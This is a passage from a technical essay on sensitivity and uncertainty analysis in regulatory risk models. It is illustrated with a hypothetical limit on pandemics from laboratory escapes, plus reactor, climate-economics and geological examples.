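Only the boundary between the first two regimes is numerical, and where "close" becomes "slightly below" is a matter of judgement. The central estimate in the laboratory example is half the limit, which would probably put the example in regime 2. The mean estimate would be somewhat closer to the limit, because the ranges for the escape rate and the chance of a pandemic extend further above their central values than below.

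The regimes are a sensible way to allocate review effort, but an application's distance from the limit means little unless we know how uncertain the inputs are. Staff would keep an application in regime 2 even if the upper end of its uncertainty range reached regime 3, although they might then review the uncertainties in more depth. A factor-of-two margin may be ample for a model built on well-documented pump failures, but it is too small in the laboratory example, where the chance of a pandemic could be four times its central value.

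If the result is already close to or above the limit, the screening test cannot rule out any input. Drouin and colleagues then treat every relevant model uncertainty as key, since any of them might raise the result further.

### Which alternative values are credible

How useful a break-even value is depends on how well the analyst judges which values are plausible. Analysts often avoid that judgement by multiplying or dividing an input by 2, 5 or 10. In the laboratory example, the conclusion would then depend on the factor chosen. Multiplying each of the three inputs in turn by 1.5 would never cross the limit, while multiplying by 5 would cross it every time. For the number of laboratories, however, a factor of 5 would mean assuming 50 in a country that has at most 12.

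Drouin and colleagues accept such factors only if they are justified on the basis of the issue that causes the uncertainty, or checked by a monitoring programme. Monitoring can work for pumps, but it would reveal little about ten laboratories with one expected escape every 50 years. EPRI lists five ways to choose a range: alternative model logic, a known probability distribution, variations in the literature, expert judgement and, last, a factor of 2 to 10.

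For example, an analyst can justify alternative values for the life of a reactor's backup batteries. The life assumed for licensing may be two to four hours after a loss of power, but operators can extend it by switching off nonessential equipment. Drouin and colleagues suggest testing a life 50% longer to represent this. If the model already includes the extension, they suggest testing a life 50% shorter, because operators under stress might not finish switching off the equipment.

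Farber questions whether officials can make such judgements well. He argues that agencies turn to break-even analysis when they know too little to give a single estimate, and that they may be no better at setting an upper bound. Groups can suppress dissent, and officials who have approved similar projects for years without an accident may come to treat the risk as negligible. He cites agencies' failures to anticipate that a tsunami could cause a reactor meltdown or that a deep-water oil rig could have a massive blowout.

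Farber accepts that it is easier to say whether a risk exceeds some value than to estimate it exactly. His objection therefore applies to the claim that a 10% chance of a pandemic is, or is not, plausible, and not to the calculation of the break-even value. The analyst should publish the break-even value beside the evidence for that claim, so that people outside the agency can judge it for themselves.

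He also warns against asking only which side of the break-even point is more likely, because a small chance of greatly exceeding it can matter more. In the laboratory example, a chance of 0.1 would put the result exactly at the limit, but 0.2, also within the range, would put it at twice the limit. An analyst who reports a key input should therefore say how far its credible values could push the result over the limit.

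### When two inputs cross the limit together

Each break-even value so far holds only when the other inputs are at their central values. Suppose the escape rate is 0.003 and the chance of a pandemic is 0.07, both below their break-even values. Changing only the escape rate would give 0.0015 pandemics a year, and changing only the chance of a pandemic would give 0.0014. Changing both gives 10 × 0.003 × 0.07 = 0.0021, which is over the limit.

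With ten laboratories, the result reaches the limit whenever the escape rate times the chance of a pandemic equals 0.0002. The break-even values therefore form a curve, and the table gives two points on it. If the escape rate is 0.003, the break-even chance of a pandemic falls from 0.1 to about 0.067. The number of laboratories also matters, although it is not key by itself. With 12 laboratories, the break-even escape rate falls from 0.004 to about 0.0033.

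*Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* calls this the crucial limitation of all one-at-a-time methods, and notes that it arises even when a model only multiplies price by quantity. The method does worse if the inputs tend to be wrong in the same direction, for instance because laboratories fail to report both escapes and the infections that follow. In *Probabilistic One-Way Sensitivity Analysis*, Awotwe, Paulden and colleagues (2016) point out that conventional tornado diagrams give biased results when parameters are correlated.

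Some methods can find limits for several inputs at once. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks*, Charitos and van der Gaag (2012) developed a procedure that calculates how far one or more probabilities can move before the recommended decision changes, and applied it to a model of an infectious disease. One-at-a-time break-even values remain a good first test because anyone can check them by hand, but they can show only that an input is important, not that the conclusion is robust.

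### Cautious assumptions that hide other inputs

A deliberately pessimistic value may be reasonable when the modeller cares only about the total. But it tends to hide other contributors, which Drouin and colleagues consider especially serious when analysts use a model to rank components.

In the reactor with two pumps, making one pump certain to fail multiplies the chance of losing cooling by 10. If a cautious analyst gives the shared power supply a failure probability of 0.05 instead of 0.001, the power supply dominates the result, and making one pump certain to fail multiplies the chance by only 1.2. The pump is as important as before, but it would fall in the ranking, and the plant might maintain it less carefully.

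A pessimistic assumption can completely hide an input's effect. For example, modelers often make the cautious assumption that the equipment in a pump room always fails when the room loses its cooling. The reliability of that equipment then has no effect on those accidents in the model, so testing it less often would appear to add no risk there.

A threshold conclusion can have the same problem. Suppose the laboratory modeller knows little about theft and adds a cautious allowance of 0.003 pandemics a year. The total rises to 0.004, twice the limit. Theft alone would exceed the limit, so neither the escape rate nor the chance that an escape starts a pandemic could change the conclusion. An analyst might decide that collecting better data on escapes would waste money. If a study then found that theft adds only 0.0002, the total would be 0.0012, back within the limit. Either input could then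 reverse the conclusion again, the escape rate at 0.0036 or the chance of a pandemic at 0.09.

When an applicant believes pessimistic assumptions have pushed a result over the limit, NRC staff expect the applicant to identify those assumptions and replace them with a more realistic analysis. This is also worth doing when the result is under the limit, if anyone plans to use the model to decide which inputs to study or which equipment to maintain.

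## Ranking parameters that vary together

In the laboratory example, an escape rate of 0.003 and a 7% chance that an escape starts a pandemic are each below their break-even values, but together they put the result over the limit. The analyst has to vary all the uncertain inputs at once to learn how often such combinations occur and which input contributes most to them.

Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, compare varying one input at a time to testing a scaffold built from several ladders by shaking one ladder at a time, which is a poor test of whether the scaffold will stand. Saltelli (2011), in *Sensitivity auditing*, gives a geometric reason why such tests are inadequate. If two inputs each have a range, their possible combinations fill a square. One-at-a-time tests stay inside the largest circle that fits in that square, which covers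 about three-quarters of it. With three inputs, the sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten, the equivalent share is about 0.25%, so nearly all the possible combinations lie in corners that the tests never reach.

One-at-a-time rankings can also depend on how far the analyst moves each input. The economist William Nordhaus tested eight inputs of DICE, his model of the climate and the economy, by increasing each input by between one and six standard deviations. *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling* (Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2014) re-examined his results for the social cost of carbon, the economic damage from one more ton of emissions. Productivity growth and climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, swapped ranks when the step increased from one standard deviation to two, and swapped back with larger steps.

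### Monte Carlo propagation

Monte Carlo simulation doesn't require choosing a step size, because each of its thousands of runs draws every input at random from that input's whole distribution. The distribution of results shows how uncertainty in the inputs propagates to the output.

For the laboratory example, suppose the analyst fixes the number of laboratories at 10, since the regulator can count them, and gives the other two inputs lognormal distributions. A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits a quantity that people know only to within some factor. The 90% interval for the escape rate runs from the central value divided by 2.5 to the central value times 2.5. For the chance of a pandemic, the factor is 4. A lognormal distribution can produce a probability above 1, but here that happens only about once in 5,000 draws, too rarely to affect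 the results.

One run might draw an escape rate of 0.0031 and a pandemic chance of 0.08, which gives 10 × 0.0031 × 0.08 = 0.0025 pandemics a year, over the limit of 0.002. Another might draw 0.0012 and 0.04, which gives 0.0005. After 10,000 runs, the share of runs over the limit would usually be within one percentage point of its true value.

This model is simple enough to solve without a computer, because the product of independent lognormal quantities is itself lognormal. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above its centre, so the standard deviations of the logarithms are:

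escape rate: ln 2.5 ÷ 1.645 = 0.557

chance of a pandemic: ln 4 ÷ 1.645 = 0.843

log of the yearly risk: √(0.557² + 0.843²) = 1.010

These lead to the following figures for the yearly frequency of pandemics:

| Summary of the result | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 × 0.002 × 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Mean | 0.001 × exp(1.010² ÷ 2) | 0.00167 |
| 95th percentile | 0.001 × exp(1.645 × 1.010) | 0.0053 |
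| Chance of exceeding the limit | chance that a standard bell curve exceeds ln 2 ÷ 1.010 | 25% |

The mean is well above the median because the risk could be further above the central estimate than below it. A risk four times the central estimate is 0.003 above it, while a risk one quarter of the estimate is only 0.00075 below it.

### The mean and the 95th percentile give opposite verdicts

The regulator has set a limit of 0.002 but has not said which summary of the distribution must meet it. With the same model and evidence, the work can go ahead if the limit applies to the mean, which is 0.00167, but the regulator has to forbid it if the limit applies to the 95th percentile, which is 0.0053.

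As described earlier, NRC staff compare the mean with their limits. One argument for the mean is that a regulator who licenses many activities will overestimate some risks and underestimate others, and the total harm depends on the average. The argument for the 95th percentile is that a pandemic could do irreversible harm, so the laboratories should have to show with high confidence that they are within the limit. But the regulator may already have allowed for this by choosing a strict limit, in which case using the 95th percentile would count the same caution twice.

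A rule based on the mean also partly accounts for how unsure experts are. Suppose they became less sure of the chance of a pandemic and widened its interval to 0.0083–0.3, a factor of 6 either side of the central value. The median risk would stay at 0.001, but the mean would rise to about 0.0021 and the regulator would forbid the work. The width of an interval can therefore be a key input even when nobody disputes the central value.

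Choosing the rule is a value judgment, since no measurement could show how much confidence the public should demand. The regulator should choose it before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick a rule to get the verdict they want.

### Shares of the variance

The most widely used way to rank inputs that vary together is to divide up the variance of the result. Variance is the average squared distance of the result from its mean. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', give the share of it that comes from each input. For a result Y and an input X, the two main indices are:

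first-order index of X = V(E[Y | X]) ÷ V(Y)

total index of X = 1 − V(E[Y | all inputs except X]) ÷ V(Y)

Here V stands for variance, E for the average, and the vertical bar for "given". To calculate the first-order index, the analyst fixes X at one value, averages the result over all the other inputs, and repeats this for many values of X. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of the result. It is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned X. The total index also includes X's interactions with other inputs. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone learned every input except X.

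When the inputs are independent, their first-order indices sum to 1 if their effects add up and to less than 1 if the inputs interact. A one-at-a-time test misses these interactions. In DICE, Anderson and colleagues found that interactions between pairs of inputs accounted for about 42% of the variance in the social cost of carbon and 61% of the variance in global emissions in 2105.

The laboratory model multiplies its inputs, so their logarithms add. The variance of the log of the risk is 0.557² + 0.843² = 0.310 + 0.710, or about 1.02. The escape rate accounts for 30% of this variance and the chance of a pandemic for 70%, with no interaction between them.

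The shares are different if the analyst uses the risk itself instead of its logarithm. The escape rate alone then accounts for about 20% of the variance, the chance of a pandemic alone for about 58%, and their interaction for about 21%. They interact because a given rise in the escape rate adds more pandemics when each escape is more dangerous. Anyone reporting a variance share should therefore state the scale. The logarithm is easier to read in this example, but the regulator's limit applies to pandemics rather than to their logarithm. On the original scale, a few very high results account for much of the variance.

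Anderson and colleagues warn that variance summarises uncertainty poorly when a distribution is skewed. They add a measure called delta, which compares the distribution of the result when all inputs vary with its distribution when one input is fixed. Taking the logarithm of the result does not change delta, so an analyst who uses it need not choose between the original and logarithmic scales.

Sobol indices used to require many model runs. For DICE, which has 51 inputs, the most direct method would take about 2.6 million runs with a sample of 1,000, and a later method would take 53,000. Anderson and colleagues used newer methods that calculate the indices from the 1,000 runs of an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, so a modeller who has already run one has little reason to omit the ranking.

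### Which input decides whether the result crosses the limit

The variance of the risk includes differences that do not affect the verdict, such as whether the true figure is 0.0002 or 0.001. Target sensitivity analysis removes them. The analyst replaces the result with a variable that equals 1 if the risk is over the limit and 0 if it is not, then calculates the same indices for that variable. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the first-order version as:

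first-order target index of X = V(E[I | X]) ÷ V(I)

where I is the yes/no variable. The average of I is just the chance of exceeding the limit, so the index measures how much that chance would move if someone learned X.

In the laboratory example, the chance is 25% at present. If someone learned that the escape rate was at the bottom of its interval, 0.0008, the chance would fall to 3%, and at the top, 0.005, it would rise to 60%. Learning the chance of a pandemic would move it further, from practically zero at 0.0125 to 89% at 0.2. Over the full distributions, the indices are:

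| Share of the variance | Escape rate alone | Chance of a pandemic alone | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log of the risk | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| In the risk | 20% | 58% | 21% |
| In whether the risk exceeds the limit | 18% | 46% | 36% |

The ranking is the same in each row, but more than a third of the doubt about the verdict comes from the interaction between the two inputs. If the escape rate is 0.003, for example, the verdict depends on whether the chance of a pandemic is above or below 0.067. The total target index adds this joint share to each input's individual share, giving 54% for the escape rate and 82% for the chance of a pandemic. An analyst who looked only at the escape rate's individual share of 18% might conclude that it hardly matters, although uncertainty about it contributes to more than half of the doubt.

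This gap between variance shares and target shares tends to widen as crossings of the limit become rarer. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) examines a model that adds its inputs and crosses its limit about 1.4% of the time. A standard engineering method, which finds the most likely way to reach the limit, gave one input an importance of 0.68, but that input alone explained only 25% of the variance in whether the model crossed the limit. Rare crossings usually require several inputs to be high together, so knowing just one of them is less useful for predicting a crossing.

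Engineers developed these methods to study structural failure. According to *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018), the first systematic study was Lemaître's 2014 doctoral thesis. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) distinguishes the target analysis from a conditional one, which identifies which inputs matter among only the runs that crossed the limit. A regulator might want both, because a risk slightly over the limit may call for new air filters, while a risk ten times over it may call for closing the laboratories.

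*Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) notes that target indices are hard to interpret unless the inputs are independent, and that estimating them can take many simulations. If a model crosses its limit once in a million runs, ten million runs yield only about ten crossings, so engineers use sampling methods that concentrate runs near the limit.

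### Comparing the runs on either side of the limit

Monte Carlo filtering uses the same simulation and needs less mathematics. Norton describes it as regional sensitivity analysis in an introductory overview of methods for simulation models. The analyst separates the runs over the limit from those under it, then compares each input's values in the two groups. If an input tends to be much higher in the runs over the limit, it helps determine whether the result exceeds the limit. If its values look the same in both groups, it has no visible effect by itself.

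A common way to measure the difference is to find the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

gap for X = largest value of |F(x | over the limit) − F(x | under the limit)|

where F(x) is the share of runs in which X is at or below x. Suppose a model of a dam has 1,000 runs, and the dam overflows in 200 of them. Peak rainfall is at or below 80 millimetres in 10% of the overflow runs and in 60% of the others. The gap at that value is 50 percentage points, and the analyst looks for the value of rainfall where it is widest. With only a few runs in one group, a gap can appear by chance, so analysts usually apply a statistical test.

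The comparison is closely related to the first-order target index. By Bayes' theorem, if an input value is twice as common in the runs over the limit as in all runs, a run with that value is twice as likely as the average run to be over the limit. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* describes some procedures that use this relation to estimate target indices from the runs over the limit. With filtering, someone with no training in statistics can look at the two groups and see which values go with a bad result.

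Filtering's weakness is that it examines inputs separately after varying them together. A model might cross its limit when two inputs are both high or both low, and stay under it otherwise. If each input is equally likely to be high or low, each will be high in half the runs over the limit and in half the runs under it. Filtering would then show no difference between the two groups of runs for either input, and both first-order target indices would be zero. Yet the two inputs together determine whether the model crosses its limit, and each has a total target index of 100%. Plotting the crossing runs with one input on each axis would reveal the pattern, but with 50 inputs there are 1,225 such plots.

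### What it would be worth to know one input

None of the measures so far considers what the regulator would do with the knowledge. The expected value of partial perfect information compares the decision the regulator would make now with the decisions it would make if it could learn one input exactly. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines it in terms of net benefit, which is the benefit of a decision minus its harm. In simplified notation:

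value of knowing X = E[best average net benefit once X is known] − best average net benefit now

The outer average is necessary because nobody knows in advance what the study will find.

To apply this, the analyst has to measure the benefit of the laboratory work in the same units as the risk. Suppose the regulator set the limit at 0.002 because it thinks the benefits are just enough to justify that many pandemics a year. Permitting the work then has a net benefit of 0.002 minus the risk, and forbidding it has a net benefit of zero. At present, the average net benefit of permitting the work is 0.002 − 0.00167 = 0.00033, so the regulator permits it.

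Suppose a study could reveal the exact chance that an escape starts a pandemic. The escape rate would still be uncertain, with a mean of 0.00234. If the study found a chance of 0.03, the mean risk would be 10 × 0.00234 × 0.03 = 0.0007, and the regulator would still permit the work. If it found 0.15, the mean risk would be 0.0035, and the regulator would forbid the work, avoiding a net loss of 0.0015. Averaged over all possible findings, the gain is about 0.00044 a year. The same calculation for the escape rate gives 0.00026.

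Knowing the chance of a pandemic would lead the regulator to forbid the work 26% of the time, and knowing the escape rate would do so 27% of the time. Knowing the pandemic chance is still worth more, because the average net loss avoided in those cases is 0.0017, compared with 0.0009 for the escape rate. This is Farber's point that an analyst should ask how far past the break-even point an input could be.

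The break-even values are also lower than in the one-at-a-time test. The regulator would forbid the work at a pandemic chance of 0.086 instead of 0.1, and at an escape rate of 0.0028 instead of 0.004. The values are lower because the other input now contributes its mean, which is higher than the central value used in the earlier test.

Knowing both inputs would be worth 0.00055, which is less than the sum of the values of knowing each one alone. This is because learning either one would sometimes be enough to make the regulator forbid the work, and the regulator can gain from forbidding it only once.

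In *Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information*, Madan, Ades and colleagues (2014) treat such a figure as an upper limit on what a study of that input could be worth, because no real study gives perfect knowledge. The limit can still rule out a study that would cost more than it could be worth. Over a ten-year permit, 0.00044 a year amounts to preventing 0.0044 pandemics. If a pandemic would kill a million people, that means saving 4,400 lives on average, so a study that resolved even a small part of the uncertainty could justify a large budget. But if it would take 30 years of records to learn anything about the escape rate, the results would come too late to inform decisions about this permit.

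The formula assumes that the regulator decides using averages. Under the 95th-percentile rule, the regulator currently forbids the work, so the usefulness of studying an input depends on how likely the result is to let the work go ahead. The chance of a pandemic would have to turn out to be 0.04 or less, which has a probability of about 40%. The escape rate would have to turn out to be 0.001 or less, which has a probability of only 11%. The regulator should therefore settle its decision rule before it decides what to study.

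### Moving the limit

*Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* lists what tends to make an input's information value large. The input must be uncertain, it must have a strong influence on the net benefit, and the decision itself must be in doubt. Variance shares reflect only uncertainty and influence. The difference becomes clear if the regulator keeps the same model but raises the limit from 0.002 to 0.05:

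| | Limit of 0.002 | Limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Escape rate's share of variance in log risk | 30% | 30% |
| Pandemic chance's share of variance in log risk | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of exceeding the limit | 25% | Less than 0.01% |
| Value of knowing the escape rate | 0.00026 | Practically zero |
| Value of knowing the chance of a pandemic | 0.00044 | Zero |

With the higher limit, even if we knew that every escape causes a pandemic, the mean risk would be 0.023, less than half the limit. So no finding about the chance of a pandemic could change the decision by itself, although that input still accounts for 70% of the variance. The value of information would also be zero if the limit were far below every plausible result, because the regulator would forbid the work whatever a study found.

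Target shares can mislead here if they are reported alone. They divide the uncertainty about whether the limit is exceeded among the parameters, and they sum to 100% even when the chance of exceeding it is one in a million. An analyst who reports the shares should also report that chance.

An input that accounts for a large share of the variance but has no information value for the current decision may still deserve study, because the regulator may later change the limit or another agency may use the same model to decide how much vaccine to stockpile.

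### The dispute over the Stern Review

In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern called for strong, early action against climate change. Critics objected that the review's damage estimates depended on a very low discount rate. Quiggin (2006) wrote in *Sensitivity analysis* that varying the inputs quickly shows that the crucial one is the rate of pure time preference, which Stern had set close to zero. In *Technical Annex to Postscript*, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2014, Stern acknowledged that his damage estimates were higher than many others and included a sensitivity analysis. Nordhaus attacked the discount rate in *Science* in 2007, and Stern maintained that his conclusions were robust.

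Saltelli and d'Hombres challenged that defence in *Sensitivity analysis didn't help* (2010). Saltelli wrote the next year that they had reconstructed the annex's analysis and found points it left untested and a large uncertainty in the estimated loss of income per person. Stern had reported that changing the assumptions had an important effect. Saltelli thought Stern should have admitted that the answer changed a great deal whichever assumptions he changed. Saltelli made the same criticism of Nordhaus, and accused both men of arguing over "precisely wrong" numbers. Anderson and colleagues attribute the problem to the use of one-at-a-time methods throughout the exchange.

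*Why economic analysis supports strong action on climate change* (Dietz and Stern, 2008) had already replied to other critics of the Stern Review. Dietz, Anderson and colleagues also wrote a final rejoinder in *World Economics*, arguing that the possibility of very large harm made cutting emissions an immediate priority. Neither reply covers the 2010 critique.

The critique gives good reason to doubt that the annex established robustness, but it does not show that Stern's recommendation was wrong. Even if the range of possible damage is wide, action is still justified when the low end exceeds the cost of acting. To test the recommendation, an analyst would vary the uncertain facts together and count how often the value of the damage avoided exceeds the cost.

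Pure time preference is a value choice, so the analyst should repeat the whole simulation at each rate that people defend, rather than draw the rate at random along with climate sensitivity. Readers could then see whether uncertainty about the climate could reverse the recommendation at a given rate, or whether disagreement over the recommendation comes from different views of how much future people count.

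### Ranges and equations taken as given

All four measures depend on the distributions that the analyst chose, so how experts arrive at those distributions matters as much as the calculation that follows. If the interval for the escape rate were proportionally as wide as the one for the chance of a pandemic, each input would account for half the variance in log risk, even though nothing about the laboratories had changed. An analyst who is overconfident about an input will therefore rank it too low and may decide not to study it.

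Saltelli uses the example of Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site of a radioactive waste repository. The safety model had 286 sub-models, and its analysts assumed that water would percolate through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Later evidence suggested that this estimate might have to be raised by four orders of magnitude. Saltelli argues that if the true rate is about 3,000 millimetres a year, the sensitivity analysis is useless because none of its runs used a rate close to that.

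The measures also take the model's equations and pathways as given, including the assumption that the two laboratory inputs are independent. Suppose theft causes 0.0012 pandemics a year and the modeller leaves it out. Adding that constant to every run would raise the mean risk from 0.00167 to 0.00287 and reverse the verdict. But a constant has no variance, so each input's share of the variance in the risk would stay the same. The analyst could not have detected the omission from those shares, even with more runs.

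Saltelli and colleagues say that variance methods succeed only if the analyst has identified every source of uncertainty, which is usually impossible to prove. They describe a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, out of a national total of about 110. De Jong and colleagues later found 35 assumptions in the calculation and asked experts to rank them by their likely influence on the result. The experts gave the top rank to the assumption that living near power lines causes leukaemia at all. A government ministry had asked for the estimate on that basis, so the assumption held in every run. If it is false, the number of extra cases is zero, but a ranking of the model's parameters would not have included this assumption.

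## Testing structural assumptions

Widening the parameters' ranges cannot reveal an assumption that holds in every run. Every run of the laboratory simulation multiplies the number of escapes by the chance that an escape starts a pandemic. With wider ranges, some runs produce more pandemics, but every pandemic still begins with an escape and none with a theft.

In March 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb whose designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the designers understood the theory but had left the decay of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy, out of their model. Better data on the reactions in the model might have narrowed the predicted range but could not have moved it to 15 megatons.

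A model with a wrong equation can give a wrong answer whatever ranges its parameters are given. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. His calculation left out heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered, and varying the other quantities could not make up for the omission.

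### Running the model again with another structure

The most direct test is to build the alternative model, run it, and see whether the result crosses the limit. Drouin and colleagues call for a new run with each credible alternative, and treat the assumption as key if any result exceeds or challenges the limit. In a reactor model, an alternative might add a combination of failures to a known accident, or it might add a new sequence of events or a whole class of accidents with its own initiating event.

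In the laboratory example, suppose the regulator compares the mean frequency, 0.00167 pandemics a year, with the limit of 0.002. Suppose also that someone steals a virus once in 375 years on average, and that a stolen virus starts a pandemic 30% of the time. Theft then adds 0.3 ÷ 375 = 0.0008 pandemics a year, which raises the mean from below the limit to 0.00247, above it. An analyst who added theft to the central estimate of 0.001 would get 0.0018, which is still below the limit, and would not see that theft changes the regulator's verdict.

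Rebuilding a large model takes a lot of work, so Drouin and colleagues allow a shortcut when the disputed part comes late in a rare sequence. If the events leading up to it are already rare enough to meet the limit, the analyst can assume the worst about everything after them. For example, the analyst might find good evidence that thefts happen at most once in 4,000 years. Even if every stolen virus started a pandemic, theft would add only 0.00025 a year, bringing the mean to 0.0019. The analyst could then leave theft out of the model without studying what thieves do with the viruses.

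Rerunning a model can test only the alternatives that someone has proposed, and the list can be long. The NRC's *Joint Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Electric Power Research Institute Workshop* (2012) records 133 sources of uncertainty that experts raised about four parts of reactor models. Doubts about the choice of model predominated in two of those parts, earthquakes and the course of an accident after the core is damaged. Testing alternatives one at a time misses combinations, as it does with parameters. Ten structural questions with two possible answers each give 1,024 models.

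### Estimates that are wrong together

The laboratory simulation draws the escape rate and the chance of a pandemic independently. This structural assumption would be wrong if unreported escapes and infections made both estimates too low.

The analyst can test this by letting the logarithms of the two inputs have a correlation, ρ, between −1 and 1:

mean risk = 0.001 × exp[(0.557² + 0.843² + 2 × ρ × 0.557 × 0.843) ÷ 2]

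With ρ = 0, this gives the original 0.00167. The mean reaches the limit of 0.002 when ρ is about 0.39 and would be 0.00266 with ρ = 1. The range for each input does not change. The mean rises because high escape rates and high chances of a pandemic now tend to occur in the same runs, where their product is largest. The median stays at 0.001, and the chance of exceeding the limit rises only from 25% with ρ = 0 to 28% when ρ is about 0.39.

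Nobody can measure this correlation directly, because it describes errors in a single pair of estimates. But an analyst can ask an expert what the chance of a pandemic would be if the escape rate turned out to be 0.005, the top of its range. With a correlation of 0.39, the central estimate of that chance would rise from 0.05 to about 0.086. An expert who gives a higher figure is assuming a correlation strong enough to reverse the conclusion.

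The two estimates could share an error even if all the laboratories were identical. This differs from the earlier case, in which the leakiest laboratories held the most dangerous viruses, a fact about the laboratories that an inspector could check.

Reactor analysts deal with the same problem routinely, under the name state-of-knowledge correlation. Drouin and colleagues illustrate it with two valves in parallel, where the system fails only if both valves fail to open. The analyst estimates both failure probabilities from the same data on valves of that type, so if the estimate is too low for one valve, it is too low for the other. If X is the uncertain failure probability, the correct mean for the pair is:

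mean of X² = (mean of X)² + variance of X

In their example, the mean of X is 0.0015. Squaring it gives about 2.3 in a million, but the correct mean of X² is 6.0 in a million, 2.7 times as high. The error grows if more than two components share the data or if the failure probability is very uncertain.

To account for estimation errors that components share, the analyst tells the program which components' failure probabilities come from the same data. In each run, the program then draws one failure probability and uses it for all of those components. The model needs this correction as well as an allowance for common-cause failures, because even valves that fail independently can share an error in the estimate of how often they fail.

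Ignoring the correlation can also remove accidents from the model. Reactor programs usually discard combinations of failures below some frequency, such as once in a billion years, because there are so many of them. A combination with an estimated frequency of 0.5 times in a billion years would be discarded, even though correcting it by a factor of 2.7 would raise it to about 1.35, above the cutoff.

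Reactor analysts know which components share data. In other fields, modellers mostly have to rely on judgement to estimate correlations, and they often leave them out. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found that most current models of AI risk assume independent parameters, with little justification. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that could be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. They consider this a strong practical reason to use fewer parameters, because each correlation is another uncertain number.

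### Logic trees

Rerunning the model with theft included reverses the verdict, but the regulator may not know whether theft is a realistic route. A logic tree can account for this uncertainty by combining the alternative structures, each with its own weight. It looks like an event tree, but its branches are competing assumptions, only one of which is right. For example, one branch might assume that the cooling system needs one pump and another that it needs two, because the analyst does not know which is true.

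If the analyst gives the structure with theft a weight of w, the overall mean is:

mean risk = (1 − w) × 0.00167 + w × 0.00247 = 0.00167 + 0.0008w

This reaches 0.002 when w is about 0.42. Under a rule based on the mean, even a regulator who gives theft only a 45% chance of being a realistic route should therefore forbid the work.

A second question shows how doubts about structure combine. Suppose the analyst gives theft a weight of 0.3 and gives a weight of 0.4 to a correlation of 0.5 between the two estimates. The weight of each complete model is the product of the weights along its path.

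| Theft route? | Correlation | Weight | Mean pandemics per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.00167 |
| No | 0.5 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.00211 |
| Yes | 0 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.00247 |
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.00291 |

The weighted mean is 0.00208, which is over the limit. It would be 0.00191 with only the doubt about theft and 0.00184 with only the doubt about correlation. Both are under the limit, so the verdict changes only when both doubts are included.

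Reactor analysts seldom use such weights. Apart from the NRC's 1990 study of reactor risk, NUREG-1150, Drouin and colleagues name one notable exception, the approach to earthquake hazard that the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee proposed in 1997. In an earthquake study, the branches might be competing equations for how quickly shaking fades with distance from a fault.

A logic tree needs branches that exclude one another and cover the realistic possibilities, and someone has to assign their weights. A structure missing from the tree has a weight of zero. The tree can also count one idea several times. If three teams publish nearly identical equations and a fourth publishes a different one, equal weights give 75% of the total to essentially one view.

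### Letting data set the weights

Bayesian model averaging starts with weights like those in a logic tree and updates them with data. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the formula:

p(Δ | y) = Σ p(Δ | Mₖ, y) × p(Mₖ | y)

Here Δ is the quantity of interest, y is the data, and Mₖ is one of the models. Each model makes its own prediction, and the overall prediction is their average, weighted by the probability of each model given the data. That probability comes from Bayes' theorem:

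p(Mₖ | y) = p(y | Mₖ) × p(Mₖ) ÷ Σ p(y | Mⱼ) × p(Mⱼ)

A model gains weight if the observed data are more likely under it than under the other models. *Bayesian Model Averaging of Chain Event Graphs for Robust Explanatory Modelling* (2022) shows that when all the models start with equal weights, these comparisons alone determine the final weights.

There is usually too little data on catastrophes to change the weights much. Suppose the regulator starts with equal weights on the models with and without theft, and 50 years pass without a pandemic. Such a record is slightly less likely under the theft model, by a factor of exp(−0.0008 × 50), or 0.96, so that model's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.49. It would take about 400 years without a pandemic to lower the weight to 0.42. Records of thefts are more informative, but it would still take about 125 years without a theft to reach 0.42.

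With plenty of data, the method has the opposite problem. If none of the models is exactly true, the weights eventually settle on the closest one, even if it describes the world poorly. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) notes that nearly all the weight can go to one model even when several predict about equally well. New data from the same source can shift the weight to a different model.

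The weights can also depend on choices that hardly affect the predictions. Yao and colleagues consider a parameter whose estimate is likely to lie between −1 and 1. Before seeing the data, an analyst might give it a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 or 100. Both curves are practically flat over the relevant range, so the estimate is nearly the same. But the wider curve spreads probability over many values that the data rule out, so the model's weight relative to its rivals falls by a factor of about ten.

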